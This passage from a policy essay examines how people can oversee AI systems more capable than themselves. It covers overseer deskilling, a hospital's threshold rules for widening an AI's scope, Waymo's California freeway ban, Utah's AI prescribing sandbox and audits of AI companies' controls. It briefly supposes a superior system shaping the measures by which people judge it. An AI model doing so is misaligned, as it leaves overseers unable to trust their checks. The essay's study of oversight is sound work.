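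That seems right about testimony but less convincing about results, because anyone can read the inflation figures. The example suggests that oversight depends at least as much on a visible target and a power of removal as on comparable minds. Rost answers that a superior system could shape the measures by which people judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether they were good measures. This worry is serious for a system that manages an economy, but less so for one whose readings surgeons regularly check. Rost himself says that a superior system may have to be kept to areas where people can judge outcomes.

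Some of Rost's other comparisons are weaker. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, is hard to examine because its developer treats it as a trade secret. It is hardly an example of superior ability, since Rost cites research in which it did no better than untrained volunteers. And because he asks only one question of each existing institution, he can't show that the six kinds of failure normally occur separately.

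A companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), partly fills that gap by rating six approaches to governing AI on all six questions. For example, Rost rates American regulation of medical AI devices "strong" for accountability, and the courts' sentencing tools "strained" for accountability but "adequate" for how easily people can correct them. Rost made all 36 ratings himself, though, and acknowledges that his sample can't separate the effects of a wide gap in ability from those of weak institutions.

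A reader might also suspect that Rost built in the result, since he asks whether people can understand and contest something he has defined as beyond them. He first replies that his questions get mixed answers when applied to existing institutions. That shows that not everything fails them, but the objection was that a superior mind was bound to fail. His second reply is better. He says the extreme case exposes an assumption nobody had needed to state. The assumption is less about who has the right to the last word than about whether they can use it. Rost says a formal power to override the system isn't enough if people lack the practical capacity to exercise it.

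### Whether overseers lose their skill

That capacity may shrink with time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, published in July 2026, argues that people keep the skill to supervise an AI system by doing the work it has taken over. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may get worse at noticing what a draft has left out. If that is right, the overseer who could once reject 24 harmful-looking proposals would gradually come closer to signing all 100.

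The article's main figure comes from flight simulators, where professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, although they had the information to catch the problem. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported a matching figure in *Automation Bias* (1998). But automation bias means trusting a machine without checking it, and the pilots may have been as skilled as ever. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students without an automated aid caught about 97% of the events that the aid failed to report, while students with the aid caught about 59%. The difference appeared too quickly for anyone to have lost a skill.

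Evidence of lost skill is thinner. The most striking comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The researchers didn't assign the examinations at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could account for some of the drop.

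Pilots seem to lose some skills and keep others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. The study is small, but the pattern is discouraging because noticing that an instrument has failed is a large part of a supervisor's job.

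There is good evidence that people check less when a machine is usually right, and some evidence that they also get worse at the work. None of these studies tests the World Economic Forum article's larger claim that oversight weakens as the AI improves. The hospital's committee has no radiological skill to lose, but it depends on radiologists who could lose theirs.

### Two calls for humans to keep control

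In the autumn of 2026, Pope Leo XIV and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, both insisted that people must stay in charge of AI. Leo told AI scientists on October 30 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also warned that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. A month later, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. One reason he gives in the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* is that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction.

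Leo's reason is that a person should have to answer for it when a state kills or imprisons someone, even if a machine would have judged the case better. His position therefore doesn't depend on the premise that leads to the regress, but it does require the person to have some real authority. An officer who approves every strike a system recommends, because he can't assess any of them, is responsible mainly on paper. His approval could obscure who is responsible about as much as giving the machine legal personhood would.

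Burnham's warning about self-improvement rests on the danger that people who give up control may be unable to take it back. This is a good reason for people to keep the last word while nobody knows how far to trust the systems, but it would be weaker if someone could show that a particular system was safe. Estlund's and Leo's objections would still apply to that system. If Burnham means "always" literally, he also needs a reason like theirs, which doesn't depend on danger.

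## How an AI's scope could be extended, reviewed and withdrawn

Even when people make the final decision about an AI system's scope, somebody has to propose each change and decide what happens to patients in the meantime. At the hospital, the vendor might propose that the system read abdominal CTs without a radiologist's review. Radiologists might keep reading those scans until the committee ruled, and any approval might expire after a year. The hospital can make each of these choices separately.

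### Six parts of a boundary decision

Courts and legislatures have devices for each part, but most of them assume a reviewer who can understand the evidence.

| Part | Legal example | What can go wrong at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Arbitrators rule first on their own jurisdiction | The committee sees only the evidence the vendor has picked |
| What holds by default | Arbitrators may continue while a court considers an objection | Patients may come to harm before anyone notices a mistake |
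| Who bears the burden of proof | American courts want "clear and unmistakable" evidence that the parties let arbitrators decide | The committee may mistake a confident report for clear evidence |
| Standard of review | Germany's constitutional court acts only on manifest breaches | A serious misreading may look ordinary |
| Who has the last word | French judges re-examine arbitrators' jurisdiction for themselves | The committee may approve everything because it can't tell proposals apart |
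| When permission expires | Guatemala accepted the International Court of Justice's power for five years | Renewal may become automatic |

A judge who hears a one-sided argument about a contract can check it by reading the whole contract. The committee can't check scans that way, so it has to control where the evidence comes from. It could test the system on the hospital's own cases and write down the pass mark before seeing any results. Checking whether the system had passed would then take only counting, though setting up the test would still take a statistician and some radiologists.

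The burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive. If it falls on the vendor, an inconclusive trial leaves the radiologists in charge. That is a sensible starting point, because the vendor knows the system best and can pay for a better trial.

The hospital can make it easier to narrow the system's scope than to widen it. Spotting a contradiction with a patient's file takes far less skill than showing that the system is fit to read abdominal scans. Any member of staff could therefore be allowed to pause the system, while only the committee could extend its scope. If a pause lapsed after a few days unless the committee confirmed it, a false alarm would do little damage.

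### How sure the committee has to be

Let *G* be the yearly benefit of an extension if the system is competent at abdominal CT, and *L* the yearly harm if it isn't. If the committee thinks the system is competent with probability *p*, the expected benefit is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the committee has to be more than 90% sure that the system is competent before it approves the extension. In the earlier Bayesian examples, the system's own claim to be competent raised the committee's confidence to 51% in one case and 83% in the other. Even at 83%, the expected net harm from approving the extension would be about 0.7 a year.

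The bar depends heavily on *G* and *L*, which are partly value judgements. If the committee thought the harm would be only four times the benefit, the bar would fall to 80% and the stronger claim would clear it. The committee should therefore settle these figures before it sees the evidence, so that nobody can adjust them to get the answer they want.

If the hospital starts with a trial it can stop at any time, *L* falls to 1 and *G* stays at 1. The threshold then drops to 50%, and even the weaker claim is just above it.

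Making the trial smaller wouldn't lower the bar. If it covered a tenth of the patients, the benefit *G* would fall to 0.1 and the harm *L* to 0.9, so the bar would still be 90%. The bar falls only if the hospital prevents a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. That usually means having a radiologist check the scans, which uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save. If her checks cut *L* to 1 but also *G* to 0.25, the bar would be 80%.

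A trial can still be worthwhile for what the committee learns from it. Suppose a competent system makes serious errors on 1% of abdominal scans and an incompetent one on 3%. The committee tests the system on 300 scans with known answers and passes it if it makes no more than four serious errors. A competent system would pass about 82% of the time and an incompetent one about 5%. If the committee was 51% confident beforehand that the system was competent, a pass would raise its confidence to about 94%, and a failure would lower it to about 17%.

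Approving the extension without this test would cause an expected net harm of about 3.9 a year. Approving it only after a passed test would bring an expected benefit of about 0.19 a year. The test is therefore worth running if its total benefit over the life of the permission outweighs the resources needed to run it. But it would wrongly reject nearly one competent system in five.

### What the trial has to measure

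Cutting *L* from 9 to 1 means preventing eight-ninths of the harm. If the radiologists' checks prevented only half, *L* would be 4.5 and the bar would be about 82%. The hospital can estimate how well the checks work by planting false reports, as it might to test a grader, but only among old scans from patients whose treatment is over.

Staff also have to follow up patients whose scans the system marked clear. If they checked only the tumours it reported, they would count its false alarms but not the tumours it missed. They should compare both the system's and the radiologists' readings with what surgery or later scans revealed.

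Stopping the trial wouldn't undo mistakes about slow-growing tumours, and those mistakes may not be discovered for years. When the system reports a slow-growing tumour, *L* stays close to 9, so a radiologist should read the scan too.

The lower bar applies only while the safeguards last. If radiologists check every scan during the trial and none afterwards, *L* goes back to 9, and the committee again has to be 90% sure.

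### Driverless cars in California

Three recent arrangements divide up the parts quite differently.

| | Driverless cars in California | An acne app in Utah | The White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The manufacturer | The company | The company |
| Default before approval | No driverless service | Only licensed professionals prescribe | The company may go ahead |
| Burden of proof | On the manufacturer | On the company | Not assigned |
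| Standard | No "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury | At least 95% agreement with doctors, and no missed exclusions | Controls work "as intended" |
| Last word | The state's motor vehicle department, subject to the courts | The state's AI office and licensing agency | The company |
| Expiry | None | 12 months, renewable twice | No permission to expire |

California lets manufacturers propose the limits of their own cars' driving. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requires a manufacturer to describe the roads, areas and conditions its cars are designed for and to certify that they can't drive themselves anywhere else. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety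 driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for a commercial permit. To move to a new type of road or a new area, it needs fresh approval and at least 25,000 more test miles.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. That month the state's DMV also extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July.

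On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", a finding that lets it act without the usual 30 days' notice. Waymo could ask for a hearing within 21 days, but the ban would stay in place in the meantime, and the DMV's director or a staff member the director chose would conduct the hearing.

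The DMV didn't need to understand Waymo's software to see that a car shouldn't be among road workers, but judging whether Waymo has fixed the problem is harder. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents came after Waymo had made corrections. Waymo now has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

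That could take a lot of evidence. If the cars still wrongly entered one in every 1,000 closures, they would have about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 closures without a mistake. A few dozen clean runs would therefore prove very little. Waymo can keep collecting evidence because it is still allowed to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

### Medical AI that acts without a doctor

The closest real case to the hospital's is Vara, a breast-screening system. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, says that a European certification from September 2026 lets it report normal screening exams in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. The scope is narrow, but normal results are harder to check than abnormal ones, so a health service would have to count the cancers later found in women the system had cleared.

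Utah has published more about how it sets limits. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can agree to waive a state rule for one product. Since October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has been prescribing acne creams and gels in the state. Patients scan their faces and fill in a medical history, and the app picks a treatment. It may not treat severe acne, minors or pregnant patients.

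HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of review for an AI app that writes acne prescriptions. For the first 100 patients, doctors review each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, they review prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them. After that, they review at least 10% of prescriptions monthly. To move up a stage, the app must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a case it has to pass to a doctor, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

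Agreement with doctors is a reasonable standard because the app's selling point is that it costs less than a dermatologist. But 100 patients are too few to test how it handles exceptions. If ten of them should trigger a hard stop and the app misses one such case in ten on average, it has a 35% chance of catching all ten. Monthly sampling is also slow to detect errors. If five of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were seriously wrong, a random 10% check would have about a 41% chance of including any of them.

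The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and that after a severe adverse event every prescription goes back to a doctor for review. Agreements are also supposed to ensure that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to doctors, which addresses one of the problems with letting a system choose its own cases.

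An earlier pilot uses software from a company called Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. The office originally let Doctronic apply for reduced supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. It now requires 250 in each group of medicines, so a good record on common drugs no longer counts towards less familiar ones. The hospital could likewise keep separate counts for livers and kidneys.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that in Doctronic's first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended and wanted more information before approving the rest. They also thought that 31% of the cases it passed to them hadn't needed a doctor. The software could make fewer needless referrals by taking more risks, so the office has to watch both figures. In an update about three months into the pilot, Utah Office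 of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged that there wasn't yet robust evidence of benefits.

In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state's AI office to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board, which knows more medicine than the office, had learned of the agreement only after the office signed it. The office and the licensing agency refused, as they had the legal power to do. But the office isn't a neutral judge, because its official aims include both fostering innovation and protecting the public. For the acne app, Nolla met the board before getting approval, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The board still has no veto, but it no longer depends entirely on what the company and the office tell it.

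### Two levels of overseer

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override it and stop it. Organisations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act gives little detail about that competence, so it partly relies on overseers already having the skill that the hospital's committee lacks.

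The legal scholar Johann Laux distinguishes two levels of overseer. A first-degree overseer can influence a decision as it is being made, like a radiologist who uses the system's reading to write her own report. A second-degree overseer can only correct decisions afterwards, like an auditor or an appeals panel. In Utah, doctors start as first-degree overseers of the acne app and become second-degree overseers as the app meets its targets.

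The distinction is useful because the two roles require different skills. Laux suggests that someone auditing a hospital's AI may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. That makes second-degree oversight more realistic for the committee, but the auditor's corrections may come too late for some patients.

Either kind of overseer may also have the wrong incentives. Laux proposes rotating auditors so that they don't come to depend on one client, though he accepts that a new auditor will know less about the system. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a match from a system that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, but Laux thinks two people are too few to gain much accuracy by pooling their judgements. Three independent overseers who were each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time by majority vote. But if five committee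 members were each guessing about a scan, their majority vote would be no more accurate than a single guess.

### Auditors for six AI companies

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on AI safety. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports.

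The auditors have a narrow task, which is to assess whether a company's controls and monitoring are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company intended its controls to catch half of all dangerous actions and they did, an auditor could truthfully report that they worked as intended. The auditors are due a month before the companies' January 31, 2027, deadline for putting minimum standards for those controls in place.

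Auditors will report to an independent committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. The quoted commitments don't let an auditor stop a release or narrow what a model may do. As with METR's assessment of Anthropic, much will depend on what the companies let outsiders see and publish. The accord still adds regular second-degree oversight, and it acknowledges that legislation may follow. A law could give a public body the power to act on an auditor's findings, as the DMV can act on a crash report.

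Choosing auditors again raises the problem of who is able to assess the assessors. Eastland reports that officials have distrusted some of the best-qualified groups because of their perceived ideology, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Auditors could answer some of that criticism by publishing predictions that others can check, such as how often a control will fail in the next six months.

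### The cost of leaving people in charge

A default that favours people does harm wherever the AI is better. In the earlier chest CT example, the system would have missed 100 fewer serious diagnoses a year than the radiologists, so each month the committee spent on a trial would mean about eight more missed diagnoses. People harmed by a delay are also harder to notice than those harmed by a machine, because a radiologist's mistakes seem normal.

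This bias comes from the default and the burden of proof, not from the threshold formula. If an extension would do three times as much good as harm, the committee should approve it at any chance of competence above 25%, even if it thinks the system is probably not competent. The hospital can change the default and the burden of proof as evidence builds up. After several years in which the system has clearly outperformed the radiologists, anyone who wants to take the work away from it should have to show why. When permission expires, the hospital could also return the system to supervised use instead of switching it off.

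California's freeway bar may do harm in this way. According to Potter, Waymo cites an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers. If that figure held on freeways, Waymo would have avoided about 82 of every 100 injury crashes on trips that people drove themselves because of the bar. But the figure covers all kinds of road, and a low average crash rate doesn't rule out a serious weakness around construction crews. Still, the bar seems broader than the fault. The DMV's rules also let it limit operating hours or require a safety driver, and either might have protected the crews while keeping some of the benefit.

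In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. In their written answers, participants often favoured letting AI carry out much of a task while people kept some involvement, oversight or final authority. They were less willing to automate tasks involving physical or mental health than tasks involving travel or communication. This gives the hospital a reason to start with a human default, but the survey had no question about whether people would accept more missed tumours in exchange for it.

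### Small extensions that add up

A committee can approve ten sensible extensions of an AI's scope and end up with an arrangement it would have rejected as a whole. If each extension had a 90% chance of being sound, and the chances were independent, all ten would be sound only about 35% of the time. That alone is no reason to reject any of them, because the benefits of the good ones might outweigh the harm from the bad ones.

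More seriously, each extension can change the risks of the others. The committee may have approved chest CTs with *L* at 9 because experienced radiologists were around to catch mistakes. If later extensions lead the hospital to halve its radiology staff, mistakes may go uncaught for longer and *L* may rise to 19. The threshold for chest CTs would then be 95%, and a system that had qualified with 92% no longer would. An annual review should therefore cover the system's whole scope, using current staffing and error rates.

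Under California's rules, a manufacturer needs new approval to raise its cars' top speed more than 15 miles per hour above the figure on the approved permit. Because the increase is measured from the permit, the manufacturer can't avoid review by adding 10 miles per hour twice. But the list of changes that need approval doesn't include a new version of the driving software, though it could alter how well the cars handle every road they already use.

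Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, raises a similar worry about Utah. According to TechTarget, she warns of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny. The hospital could require in its contract that each major update pass the original 300-scan test again, with fresh scans, before the system reads anything unsupervised.

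Gradual extension can also make permission hard to withdraw. When California took Waymo off the freeways, passengers could still drive themselves or find another ride. But a hospital that had let most of its radiologists go would have too few left to read the scans if it withdrew the AI's permission. To keep that option, it has to employ enough radiologists to take over the work and give them enough scans to stay in practice.
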